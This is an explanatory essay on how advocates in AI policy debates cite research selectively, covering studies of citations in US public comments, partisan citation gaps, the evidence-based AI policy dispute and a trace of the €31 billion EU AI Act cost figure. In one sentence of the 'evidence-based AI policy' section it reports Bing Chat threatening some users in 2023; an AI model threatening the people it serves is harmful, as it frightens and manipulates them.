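# How advocacy writing on AI selectively cites research, and how AI models should weigh it

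## Advocacy, evidence and the assistant that summarizes them

A legislative aide has two reports on a bill that would make AI companies pay for an outside safety audit before they release a new model. One is from an industry association that opposes the bill, and the other is from a campaign group that supports it. Each has about a hundred footnotes, many citing scientific papers. The aide gives both reports to an AI assistant and asks what researchers have found about such audits.

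The bill and the reports are invented, but requests like this one are routine. In March 2026 the US Senate's information office approved three assistants, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, for work with official Senate data. The memo, which 404 Media printed in full in *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*, recommends Copilot for "summarizing information, preparing talking points and briefing material, and conducting research and analysis." FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* reports that the Senate had previously allowed such tools only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data.

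Both of the aide's reports are advocacy writing, which covers reports, letters, testimony, comments and articles written to win support for a policy. Advocates cite research partly because governments ask for it. In 2021 a Biden administration memorandum committed federal agencies to decisions guided by the best available science and data. In 2025 the Trump administration withdrew that memorandum and told agencies to rely on reproducible and transparent science. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), which counted the citations in public comments on US AI rules, sees the same idea behind both orders, that policy should rest on evidence.

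### Why advocates choose their evidence

Nobody expects an advocate to argue the other side's case. In a typology by the sociologist Carol Weiss, set out in the National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012), advocates make "tactical" use of research when they cite it to support or challenge a particular proposal, as opposed to "instrumental" use, in which officials apply a finding directly to a decision. Scientists often complain that policymakers use evidence only to confirm what they already believe. The Council replies that once one side argues from evidence, its opponents find that evidence harder to ignore or leave unchallenged, so even arguments over "my science versus your science" bring science into the debate. The political scientist Roger Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, goes further and calls advocacy "fundamental to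 a healthy democracy."

This defence works best where an opponent responds. Courts assume that one will, but their rules still limit what an advocate may leave out. According to the commentary on Kansas Courts' *Rule 3.3*, a lawyer must present the client's case forcefully and need not give an impartial account of the law, but must not let false statements mislead the court. ABA Journal's *Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority* explains that a lawyer who knows of a controlling authority directly against the client must also tell the judge about it if the other side has not.

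Policy advocates have looser rules. Under the Ohio Lobbying Association's *OLA Model Standards of Conduct*, lobbyists should be truthful and try to provide correct, current and accurate information. *What Codes of Conduct Do?*, from AALEP, a European association of policy advocates, says most lobbying codes also ask for "complete" information. It is unclear how far that word obliges a lobbyist to mention an unfavourable study, and the aide would be unwise to count on a lobbyist doing so.

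So the industry association and the campaign group may both have behaved properly. The trouble comes when a reader mistakes either group's selection for all the studies that bear on the question.

### Three moves, and how they differ from falsehood

Selective citation, or cherry-picking, means citing the studies that favour a conclusion and leaving out comparable ones that do not. For example, a campaign group might write that "three studies have found that outside audits reduce serious failures" while omitting five comparable studies that found no reduction. A writer who leaves out a badly run or irrelevant study has done nothing wrong. Researchers cite selectively too. Catalog of Bias' *One-sided reference bias* defines the fault as authors restricting their references to works that support their position. It need not be deliberate, since a writer may have searched with words that favour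 one answer or read only the work of like-minded colleagues.

An appeal to prestige uses the name of a journal, university or author as the reason to believe a finding. The industry association might write: "No serious person can doubt that audits drive start-ups abroad, since the finding comes from a leading university and a leading journal." Naming the source helps readers find the study. Here, though, the association relies on the names instead of reporting what readers need to know, such as how many start-ups the researchers followed, for how long, and what they compared them with.

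Out-of-scope extrapolation means using a finding to support a claim about cases the study did not cover, without giving reasons why the finding should apply to them. A study's scope is the people, tasks, systems, setting, outcome and period to which its finding applies. For example, a writer might claim, "Programmers at one bank finished coding exercises 25 percent faster with an AI tool, so AI will make the whole workforce 25 percent more productive." The writer goes from programmers to all workers, from exercises to real jobs, from one bank to an economy and from speed to productivity.

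Some of those steps might be defensible, and policy would be impossible if nobody reasoned beyond the cases in a study. The National Research Council describes a school district deciding whether to set up charter schools. The district cares less about a nationwide comparison of schools than about how a charter school would do under its own conditions. Somebody has to judge whether the national result applies there, and can give reasons such as similar pupils or funding. An extrapolation is at fault when no such reasons support it.

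Selective citation differs from fabrication, in which a writer invents a study, a figure or a quotation, and from error, in which a writer misreads a table, drops a decimal point or cites the wrong paper. A patient reader can catch fabrication or error by comparing the report with the sources it cites.

The same comparison can miss selective citation. In the invented example, failures fell in three of the eight audit studies but not in the other five. The campaign group cites only the three, quotes each one correctly and gives page numbers. An assistant that only checked the footnotes would find nothing wrong, yet the report would leave readers thinking that all the findings agree. Counting studies is a crude way to weigh them, because the three might be far better than the five, but a reader who has never heard of the five cannot compare their quality.

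### Preprints, reviews and retrieval

A footnote can cite papers at different stages of review. A preprint is a paper made public before peer review, in which a journal or conference asks other researchers in the field to look for faults, request changes and advise the editors whether to publish. Reviewers usually judge the manuscript as written and do not repeat the experiments, so a preprint can be sound and a journal article can be mistaken. Tran and colleagues do not treat peer review as a measure of quality for their own purposes. They also record each paper's status on the day an organization cited it, because a preprint cited in one year's testimony may be a journal article by the next.

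The number of studies that tested a claim often matters more than the status of any one of them. Suppose twenty teams test a kind of audit that has no effect. Under the usual 5 percent significance threshold, each team has a one-in-twenty chance of reporting an effect anyway. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one team does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. An advocate can then cite that team's paper accurately, even though the audit has no effect.

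A systematic review is the standard protection against this. Reviewers set the question and the criteria for including studies in advance, search for every study that meets them, assess how well each was done and report what the studies find together. Catalog of Bias says reviewers should follow a protocol published beforehand, name the databases, report the searches and explain how they selected articles. An outsider can then repeat the search and see whether anything is missing. An ordinary literature review, in which an expert discusses the papers that seem important, may be wise and well informed, but an outsider cannot check it in this way. Even a careful systematic review cannot repair weak studies.

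How much of this material reaches an assistant depends on retrieval, the search for documents before it answers. The system turns the user's question into search queries and gives the model passages from the top-ranked results. The model writes its answer from those passages and what it learned in training. Tran and colleagues used retrieval for a narrower job. For each citation they could not otherwise classify, Claude Opus 5 searched the web using the citation's wording, identified the source, assigned it to a category and rated its own confidence. The researchers kept only the high-confidence results and classified the rest by hand.

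In the opening example, the aide has already chosen the documents. According to the Senate memo, Copilot does not search shared folders, email or other Senate resources on its own and has only the Senate data that a user puts in the prompt. An assistant that reads only the two reports is limited to the audit research that advocates selected for each one, plus whatever it retains from training. Searching helps but doesn't guarantee balance, because a query that repeats one report's wording can return pages written by that report's allies.

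### The issue advocate and the honest broker

Pielke's 2007 book *The Honest Broker* describes the roles that experts can take when they deal with policymakers. An issue advocate tries to narrow the range of choices, often to a single preferred outcome, while an honest broker of policy alternatives tries to clarify that range or sometimes expand it. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* points out that the distinction applies when uncertainty is high and people disagree about values. Both conditions hold for AI regulation.

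Pielke explains the roles with an analogy, retold in a review in American Scientist, about a visitor who wants advice on where to eat. The issue advocate steers the visitor towards a favourite restaurant. The honest broker provides information on all the restaurants and must leave the choice to the visitor. In a passage of the book that Adler (2007) quotes in *Devaluing Science*, the decision-maker narrows the options according to "his or her own preferences and values."

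An assistant that summarizes policy evidence has the honest broker's job. The aide did not ask which report to believe or how the legislature should vote. Part of the question is factual, and Pielke gives questions that science can answer to a separate role, the science arbiter, most familiar as an expert advisory committee. But a summary for a legislator also has to show what the findings leave open, such as whether audits work for some models and not for others, or whether a cheaper measure would do as well. Including these possibilities does not require false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence clearly favours one.

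The assistant's role can change with the request. The Senate memo lists talking points among Copilot's uses, and an aide who asks for talking points against the bill is openly asking for advocacy. The danger is that an aide asks for a summary and gets advocacy instead. Pielke calls an expert who hides advocacy behind a façade of science a "stealth issue advocate," and considers this the fastest way to politicize science. An assistant could have the same effect without any intent. If it restates the campaign group's three studies in a neutral tone and doesn't name the group, the aide loses the best clue that the studies were selected.

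Pielke also doubts that any one person can be an honest broker on a heated issue. People disagree about what the science says, everyone has biases, and on most policy issues no one knows everything relevant. Pielke would leave the work to committees, ideally within authoritative bodies with good connections to policymakers. An assistant can read far more than one adviser could, which makes limited knowledge less of a problem. Bias may be a worse problem, because a single slightly biased model would pass its bias on to every office that uses it.

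### The steps of the task

To answer the aide well, an assistant has to do six things:

1. Trace each important claim from the report back to the study it came from, and compare the two.
2. Check the scope of that study against the breadth of the claim.
3. Look for comparable studies that the report's writers left out.
4. Decide what the name of the journal, university or author adds, if anything.
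5. Weigh the evidence, and work out how far the advocate's chosen study should change a conclusion once the other studies are in view.
6. Write a summary that is fair to each side and accurate about the evidence.

The steps come in this order because an assistant must find a study before it can judge the study's scope, and must know the scope before it can tell which other studies are comparable. Prestige comes fourth so that the assistant doesn't accept a claim because of a famous name before looking at the methods. The assistant will sometimes have to return to an earlier step, for instance when a newly found study shows that the claim was about something else.

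Testers have to read a great many of an assistant's answers to find out whether it does all this reliably, and equally well for opponents and supporters of a bill. They often give part of that work to a model grader, a language model that reads each question and answer and scores the answer against a written description of what a good one contains. The grader can score thousands of answers in the time a person needs for a few dozen. But it may share the faults of the model it is scoring, so testers need people to score a sample of the same answers and see whether the scores agree.

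## How organizations cite research when they argue about AI policy

Researchers know more about what organizations cite in AI policy debates than about whether they cite it fairly. The fullest count comes from Tran and colleagues, whose November 2026 study covers public comments to US federal agencies. Before issuing a final rule, an agency generally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them. Companies, campaign groups, universities and private citizens all comment, so researchers can compare how different advocates argue over the same questions.

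### Counting the citations in 2,664 comments

Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for terms such as "large language model." From 10 agencies, they kept 40 dockets (public files on a proposed rule or a request for information). Each docket had to be strongly related to AI and to have led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets had drawn 13,698 comments. The team dropped 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about four fifths of them from individuals. They then removed unreadable files, supplementary attachments and near-identical letters from mass campaigns, which left 2,664 comments.

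Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, identified the citations, using separate prompts for comments that cite by hyperlink, footnote and reference list. In a check against 101 comments in which people had marked every citation by hand, the model found 90 percent of the citing sentences, and 82 percent of the sentences it returned were correct. For links and footnotes, both figures were close to 80 percent. Errors of that size have little effect on a comparison of large groups as long as the model makes them equally often for each group. The published accuracy figures cover all commenters together, so they don't show whether it does.

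The team classified 26,540 citations: 14,403 to websites, 5,364 to research articles, 5,095 to government sources and 1,678 to legal ones. They sorted most of them with simple rules, such as looking for web addresses ending in ".gov." Of the 2,714 left over, Claude Opus 5 classified 1,355 with high confidence. People checked 623 of those and found three mistakes. The website category is loose, covering news stories and blog posts as well as technical reports that companies publish on their own sites.

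Long comments contain more citations than short ones, so a raw comparison would partly measure length. The team therefore fitted a negative binomial regression, a standard model for counts in which a few cases are very large. In outline it is:

log(expected citations) = a + b(type of commenter) + 1.26 × log(words) + organization + docket

The last two terms allow for organizations that cite heavily wherever they comment and for dockets where comments generally have more citations. The term b compares each type of commenter with businesses, for comments of the same length. For universities b is 0.876, so a university comment has about e^0.876, or 2.4, times as many citations as a business comment. The table gives the ratios for each type of commenter and source, with businesses set at 1. An asterisk marks a ratio whose 95 percent confidence interval includes 1, so the data do not clearly separate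 that group from businesses.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Government sources | Legal sources | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 8.16 | 1.59* | 1.19* | 1.52* |
| Civil society organization | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 2.20 | 2.55 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 5.57 | 3.41 | 2.84* | 1.63* |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.13* | 2.29 | 3.33 | 1.73 |
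| Individual | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The largest ratio, 8.16 for universities and research, has a wide interval (4.56 to 14.60) and compares low citation rates. Based on the model's coefficients, a typical business cites about one research article for every four comments of average length, while a typical university cites about two per comment.

Trade associations often represent companies that also submit their own comments. The associations cite legal and government sources far more than the companies do, and Tran and colleagues suggest that companies comment informally and leave the legal argument to their associations. If so, the gap between businesses and everyone else makes industry as a whole appear to offer less documented argument than it does.

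The study looked for "information capture," in which regulated firms gain influence by supplying more technical material than anyone else can. It found little sign of this in the comments alone. But companies can describe their own systems from direct knowledge without citing anything, and they also reach officials through lobbying, testimony and the press.

Tran and colleagues also sort commenters into Pielke's roles, but this goes further than their data allow. They call civil society groups honest brokers because these groups cite every kind of source, and they call businesses issue advocates because businesses cite little and rely on websites. But they did not record which policies a comment supported. A campaign group that cites a statute, a news story, an agency report and a journal article all in favour of one bill is still an issue advocate. They also describe civil society groups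 as "drawing on whatever sources support their position," which is hard to reconcile with calling them honest brokers.

### Preprints and self-citation

The team could establish the publication status of 4,451 citations to research. Of these, 1,867 (41.9 percent) were to papers that were still preprints when the comment was submitted. The raw share ranged from 26.4 percent for trade associations to 51.0 percent for civil society organizations, but no type of commenter differed reliably from any other after the team adjusted for comment length and repeat commenters. By the time of the study, 401 of the 921 distinct preprints had passed peer review. How much the other 520 should concern a regulator depends on how well peer review predicts whether a finding holds up.

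Tran and colleagues write that their 41.9 percent is nearly identical to a figure for "AI policy documents," which they report as 40 percent in 2024, but the two figures are less comparable than they look. *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025), an earlier version of the work behind the 40 percent figure, covers academic papers with the keywords "AI" and "policy" and says explicitly that it does not study official policy documents. It also uses a different measure from Tran and colleagues. It counts the share of papers that cite at least one preprint, so a paper with a hundred references counts in full even if only one of them is a preprint.

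Of the 779 commenters in this part of the study, 55.8 percent cited themselves at least once, either by linking to their own website or by citing a paper by one of their own researchers. Thirty-eight of them made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations, about 55 percent. These 38 were 13 civil society organizations, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade groups. Because these are raw totals, an organization that files long comments in many dockets will rank high even if it cites itself at an ordinary rate. Rates do vary, though, and the team estimates that most organizations cite themselves at between 0.17 and 5.85 times the typical rate for their type.

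Based on earlier work on food companies' submissions to health consultations, the team expected businesses to cite themselves most, but they found no reliable difference between types of commenter. A follow-up limited to research papers did find a difference, which the team presents as a lead for further work. When businesses cited their own research, 64.1 percent of those citations (75 of 117) went to preprints, compared with 48.6 percent for civil society organizations and 38.5 percent for universities.

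An opponent of the industry could easily read too much into that 64.1 percent. Universities cited their own research far more often than businesses did. It made up 40.3 percent of the works they cited, compared with 15.6 percent for businesses, and they cited their own preprints 178 times, compared with 75 times for businesses. A company whose researchers seldom submit to journals would also have a high percentage, even if it didn't choose weaker papers for regulators. The paper's discussion section states that business commenters "most often refer to their own research," but its own table contradicts this. An AI assistant that summarized the discussion without checking the table would repeat the mistake.

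### What the two parties cite

The comments cover one policy area. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, Science, 2025) covers US politics more broadly. It matched 424,199 scientific references to the documents that contained them. The documents were 49,345 reports and hearings from congressional committees and 191,118 publications from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning, from the mid-1990s to 2021.

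Documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control. Among think tanks, left-leaning documents were more than five times as likely to cite science as right-leaning ones. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it produced on average 196 more scientific citations in the following two-year Congress. This comparison is better evidence than the overall gap because it follows the same committee through a change of party. However, hearing documents include witnesses' prepared statements, so witnesses chose some of the citations counted for each party's committees.

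The parties also cite different papers. Only 5 to 6 percent of the cited papers had citations from both sides, partly because a paper cited only once cannot be shared. To estimate the overlap expected by chance, the researchers shuffled the party labels at random while keeping fixed how often each paper was cited and how many citations each party made. The shuffled data gave an overlap of 12 to 13 percent. Among papers with at least two citations, the observed overlap was 31.1 percent in Congress, where chance would give 58.7 percent, and 20.5 percent among think tanks, where chance would give 50.6 percent.

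Furnas and colleagues found that the overlap in citations stayed low even when they paired documents with almost identical titles, which suggests that it isn't just a result of the parties working on different subjects. In one pair, on the minimum wage, the left-of-center Urban Institute and the right-of-center Employment Policies Institute cited 62 papers between them and had one in common. The Urban Institute's document drew on studies of how a higher minimum wage affects the distribution of income, while the Employment Policies Institute's drew almost entirely on studies of employment and labour supply.

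That pair is the best argument both for the researchers' worry and for caution about it. A legislator voting on the minimum wage needs both literatures, and anyone who read only one of the documents would miss half of what matters. But each institute may have cited the literature on its own question completely and fairly. Low overlap alone doesn't show whether an institute left out studies it disliked or asked a different question.

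Furnas and colleagues consider several other explanations for the gap in volume. In their survey of about 3,500 people who work in or around government, 96.0 percent of Democrats and 63.7 percent of Republicans trusted scientists, at least partly, to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. Scientists who vote are mostly Democrats, so they may study questions that Democratic politicians care about, giving those politicians more to cite. A preliminary check of hearing witnesses found no sign that Republicans made up the difference with experts from outside universities and research bodies, though Republicans may use sources that the data miss. The paper's acknowledgements list funding from the Alfred P. Sloan and Peter G. Peterson foundations and from two progressive organizations, Tides Advocacy and Data for Progress. The data and code are public.

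Both this study and its successor may be weakened by their reliance on Overton, an index of policy documents that detects references by text-mining. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found scholarly references in 7.7 percent of the 17.5 million Overton documents it examined, with large differences by type of source, year, country and language. It did not compare political parties, but if one side's think tanks more often cite books or working papers that the software fails to match, that side will seem to cite less science than it does.

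The successor study, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026), pooled citations from Congress and the think tanks. Both political sides had cited 6.70 percent of the papers, compared with 14.08 percent expected by chance. Economics, energy and pharmacology reached about half the expected rate, while computer science, the field closest to AI, reached only 20 to 25 percent of it. The congressional documents end in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT came out, so they are weak evidence of how the parties cite AI research now.

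Papers that both sides cited tended to be older and much more heavily cited by scientists, with roughly 63 times the average citations for their field, compared with about 35 times for papers that only one side cited. Furnas and Wang suggest that the parties may converge on research once evidence has built up, but AI policy often has to be made before then. In the earlier study, preprints made up less than 2 percent of the papers that only one party's committees cited and 1.7 to 3.4 percent of those that only one side's think tanks cited, compared with 41.9 percent in the AI comments. One measure counts papers and the other counts citations, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people arguing over AI are working with much newer research than Congress usually sees.

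### From counting citations to reading them

None of these studies compares supporters of a particular rule with its opponents, but a study of tobacco regulation does. *Evidentiary Support in Public Comments to the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products* (Hemmerich, Klein and Berman, 2017) analyzed the discussion of flavours in key comments on a 2014 proposal by the US Food and Drug Administration to regulate e-cigarettes. Opponents of regulation were more likely than supporters to rely on sources that were not peer-reviewed and on sources with conflicts of interest.

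The tobacco study's result can't be assumed to hold for AI. The study covers selected comments on one product, from an industry with an unusual history. In the AI comments that Tran and colleagues studied, businesses and other commenters did not differ reliably in their use of preprints. Tran and colleagues could not repeat the tobacco comparison because they sorted commenters by type rather than position, and businesses disagree among themselves about AI rules, as do civil society groups.

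A citation count also treats every mention of a paper alike. Suppose one comment cites an experiment as proof that safety audits work, and another cites the same experiment to point out that it lasted two weeks and involved a single company. A citation count would record the two comments as agreeing. Furnas and Wang warn that the two parties may interpret a shared paper differently. Tran and colleagues say their main limitation is that they did not examine the context in which a commenter cites a source, so their numbers can't be used to tell whether a particular study supports the sentence that cites it.

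Nor do the counts show what each organization could have cited and didn't, so a difference in citations is not proof of cherry-picking.

In *‘It will harm business and increase illicit trade’*, Evans-Reeves, Hatchard and Gilmore (2014) examined 74 pieces of evidence that four tobacco companies had cited to a UK consultation on plain packaging. They assessed the relevance and quality of each piece, whether the industry had a connection to it, and whether the companies had disclosed that connection. They judged the quality to be poor. A companion study, *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation*, looked at how the companies criticized research that supported plain packaging. The four submissions ran to 1,521 pages, so it covered only two of the companies. Reading each citation is a much better way to judge whether research was cited fairly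 than counting citations, and an AI assistant could help with the volume.

### The dispute over "evidence-based AI policy"

Advocates also argue about how much evidence a government should have before it acts. In September 2024, 17 academics argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) that AI policy should rest on scientific understanding and that "highly committal" measures should meet a high standard of evidence. The same month, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have put safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, and said that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science.

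The strongest reason for this position is that a law aimed at a misunderstood risk can do more harm than good. It uses up political effort, burdens useful work and may leave the real danger untouched. The statement therefore calls for research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools. For example, if a chatbot only repeats what a search engine would find, restricting the chatbot will protect nobody, and the same effort might do more good in controlling dangerous materials.

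In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that the existing evidence is biased, and that a government that waits for more before acting will systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Developers can readily train a model to stop openly insulting a group, but subtler bias in how it describes people persists and is harder to study. And a clean record is weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth.

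Their best argument follows from this and concerns disclosure rules. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which covers how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register large models, report incidents or document risk assessments. They concede that a lack of evidence can be a fair reason to postpone substantive regulation, but it is a poor reason to postpone process regulation, which would produce the missing evidence. A government that demands proof of harm before it requires companies to report harm may never get that proof.

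Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for evidence with the way tobacco and fossil fuel companies once used uncertainty to delay regulation. They set a passage from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing SB 1047 beside a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and a climate sceptic's 1990 paper, and invite readers to guess which is which. The passages do sound alike, but whether a call for more evidence is reasonable depends on the state of the research at the time, which similar wording can't establish. In 1965 the demand for more proof was unreasonable because the US Surgeon General had already reported that smoking causes lung cancer, but the same words can be reasonable when the evidence is thin.

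Their point about money is harder to dismiss. Much AI research comes from the companies that regulation would affect. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues, citing earlier work by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, add that a large majority of computer science faculty have worked for or received money from large technology companies. They also report that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 statement had ties to for-profit companies that it did not disclose. The five include a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several AI firms. A later note said that some authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them.

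Readers should have had that information, but it does not refute the statement. The argument about misdirected laws is as good or bad as it would be from anyone else. The funding also does not show that a given result is wrong or that the funder influenced it. Its most likely effect is on which questions researchers study. If few people have the money or access to investigate a certain harm, an honest search of the literature will find little about it, and an advocate can truthfully say that there is no evidence.

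The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues thank Rishi Bommasani and Dawn Song, who co-wrote the statement, for discussions. Bommasani and Song also belonged to the working group that published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. The report counts modelling, prediction and historical experience as evidence, alongside harms that have already happened. That definition answers part of the objection about unprecedented risks, since a government that accepts it need not wait for a disaster before it acts.

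Both sides want governments to help produce evidence. They disagree more about costs and timing. Casper and colleagues describe the downside of process rules as practically negligible next to the risks of AI, but they base this on the nature of the rules and do not estimate what compliance would cost a small developer. Supporters of a high standard of evidence also have to explain what a government should do about a severe risk if conclusive proof would come only with the harm.

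## Tracing a quoted figure to the study it came from

Some advocates estimate the cost of AI regulation. In 2021 a think tank estimated that the EU's AI Act would cost €31 billion, and "€31bn" appeared again in a magazine headline in March 2026.

An assistant should trace a quoted figure back to its original source. A news story may cite a press release, which cites a report, which cites a study, and the number can change its meaning at any step. The assistant should find the sentence or table in the study that contains the number, because summaries often drop the conditions attached to it. It should check the unit, such as whether a sum covers one year or five, and Europe or the world. For a percentage, it should check the denominator, since "five percent succeeded" could mean five percent of all companies or only of those that tried. It should also check what the researchers assumed, and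 whether they gave a range and the advocate quoted only the top of it.

The last step is to check whether the researchers who ran the study have objected to how it was cited, and whether the advocate has answered. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2011 review that reported how many focus groups earlier studies had run. Other researchers cited it as recommending a number. The review team replied that they had recommended none, and found the same kind of mistake in 50.7 percent of the citing articles they examined. An objection doesn't settle the matter, since researchers may be defending their own work, so the assistant should also read the advocate's reply.

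Misquotation is common even among scientists with no policy to promote. Liu and colleagues cite a review of medical journals which estimated that 25.4 percent of quotations contained an error and 11.9 percent contained a major one.

### The €31 billion AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Most of its duties would apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that decides who gets into a school. Later that year Benjamin Mueller, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation (CDI), wrote in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20 percent. CDI is part of a US think tank that Tech Monitor calls pro-industry.

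Mueller's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, cites the Commission's own impact assessment as its starting point. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a research institute, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the page numbers CDI cited do not exist in that document. The numbers come from a separate report, the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which CEPS wrote with the firms ICF and Wavestone.

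The researchers started with an imaginary AI system worth €170,000. They estimated that meeting the Act's five sets of requirements, such as those on training data and human oversight, would take 343 hours of staff time a year. At €32 an hour, that is €10,977. They added €18,300, mostly for extra staff and security testing, which brought the total to €29,277, or 17.2 percent of the system's value.

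The researchers then applied this cost to two forecasts of AI investment. The higher forecast puts EU investment at about €182 billion from 2021 to 2025, and 17.2 percent of that is €31.3 billion. CEPS concluded that CDI had probably calculated its figure this way. The results are close but don't match exactly, since CDI gives €10.9 billion for 2025 alone and the CEPS study gives €11.4 billion. The €31.3 billion also includes €2.7 billion for 2021, although the researchers assumed that the law would take effect in 2022.

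CEPS did not dispute the 17 percent figure, but it objected to the total CDI had multiplied it by, because the main costs apply only to high-risk systems. The study assumed that 10 percent of systems would be high-risk, and the Commission expected 5 to 15 percent. At 10 percent, the €31.3 billion falls to about €3.1 billion. The Commission's range gives €1.6 to €4.7 billion.

The other correction accounts for firms already doing some of what the Act requires. For example, a company that sells software has its own reasons to check that the software is accurate, so the law adds less than the full cost of checking. The researchers discounted costs by about 9 percent at first and 36 percent by 2025. This correction is the weaker of the two because they assumed that no industry could save more than half the cost, judged each industry's preparedness by how much data it handles, and assumed that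 preparedness would rise steeply by 2025.

The table gives the five-year cost to the EU in billions of euros, calculated from the study's yearly figures. The "discounted" columns exclude the cost of what firms already do.

| Share of AI systems covered | High forecast | High forecast, discounted | Low forecast | Low forecast, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 31.3 | 24.2 | 13.6 | 10.4 |
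| 35% | 11.0 | 8.5 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| 15% | 4.7 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

CDI's figure, in the top left corner, is the highest in the table. CDI had some reason to use the high forecast, which the researchers thought more likely, but much less reason to assume that the Act's main costs would fall on every AI system.

### Mueller's defence

Mueller told Tech Monitor that the 10 percent was arbitrary. By Mueller's count, the sectors with high-risk uses under the Act made up as much as 35 percent of the European economy, and regulators could add to the list later. Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021), in *More Than Meets The AI*, quote the study's own statement that the true share of high-risk systems "is unknown." This is CDI's best point, because the 10 percent was an assumption, and CEPS accepts that other researchers could challenge it.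 Mueller says in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* that the whole debate depends on this share.

Doubt about the share is a reason to give a wide range, and €31 billion is right only if the share is 100 percent. At Mueller's own 35 percent, the cost before any discount is €11 billion. Even that is probably too high, because the proposal covered only particular uses within a sector. In education, according to CEPS, it covered systems that assess students or decide who is admitted.

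Barczentewicz and Mueller also argue that the draft defined AI far too broadly. On their reading, a spreadsheet macro that checks whether an applicant lives in a school's catchment area would count as high-risk AI. If they are right, forecasts of AI investment leave out much of the software the law would regulate, and the real cost could be well above the figures in the table. They add that the rules would deter new companies, a loss the study's totals don't include. Both arguments are reasonable, but they would need a new estimate and don't explain how CDI arrived at €31 billion.

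CDI's figure for small firms is easier to defend. Mueller wrote that a small business could pay "up to €400,000" for one high-risk product. CEPS had estimated that a quality management system (the procedures a firm uses to control how it makes its products) would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. CDI seems to have added the yearly cost to the top of the range. CEPS objects that a firm pays this much only if it has no such system already. Mueller correctly replies that new firms are the ones without a system, and "up to" marks the figure as a maximum.

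Some of the CEPS study's estimates may be too low. Its totals leave out certification, which the researchers priced separately at €16,800 to €23,000 for a single product. Most of the experts at a workshop also told them that €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists. Doubling that wage would raise the 17.2 percent figure to 23.7 percent.

An assistant could put this in two sentences: "A 2021 study for the European Commission implies that meeting the draft Act's requirements would cost the EU about €1 billion to €2.4 billion over five years, excluding certification, if a tenth of AI systems were high-risk. CDI's €31 billion figure comes from applying the study's cost estimate to all AI investment."

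The assistant could not have relied on press coverage to trace the figure. DataGuidance, a legal news service, dropped the condition as CDI did, in a headline putting compliance at "17% of total AI investment costs." Tech Monitor attributed the support study to the European Investment Bank. It also reported €10.9 billion as the investment Europe would lose over five years, while CDI's press release gives it as the compliance cost for a single year.

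### The same figure in 2026?

*€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026) appeared in The Parliament Magazine in March 2026. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl heads DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, and was asking the EU to postpone and loosen parts of the Act. The €31 billion figure appears only in the headline, and neither the text nor the reference list explains it.

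The €31 billion figure is probably CDI's. Bonefeld-Dahl also claims in the article that compliance costs could cut AI investment by 20 percent and take up to 40 percent of a small firm's profits. CDI published both numbers in 2021, and she does not credit it for either. No combination of the other costs in the article adds up to €31 billion. Still, this is an inference, and an editor may have written the headline, so an assistant should say the figure is "probably" CDI's and give the reason.

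The article's text gives a different figure, €3.3 billion a year, as DIGITALEUROPE's estimate. It cites DIGITALEUROPE's *The Executive Brief* (2025), which credits the CEPS study and states the assumption that the Act covers 10 percent of AI products. In the CEPS study, €3.3 billion is the high estimate for the whole world in 2025 at 10 percent coverage. The same table gives €347 million to €726 million for the EU. DIGITALEUROPE seems to have copied the wrong row, which would make its figure more than four times the study's high estimate for the EU.

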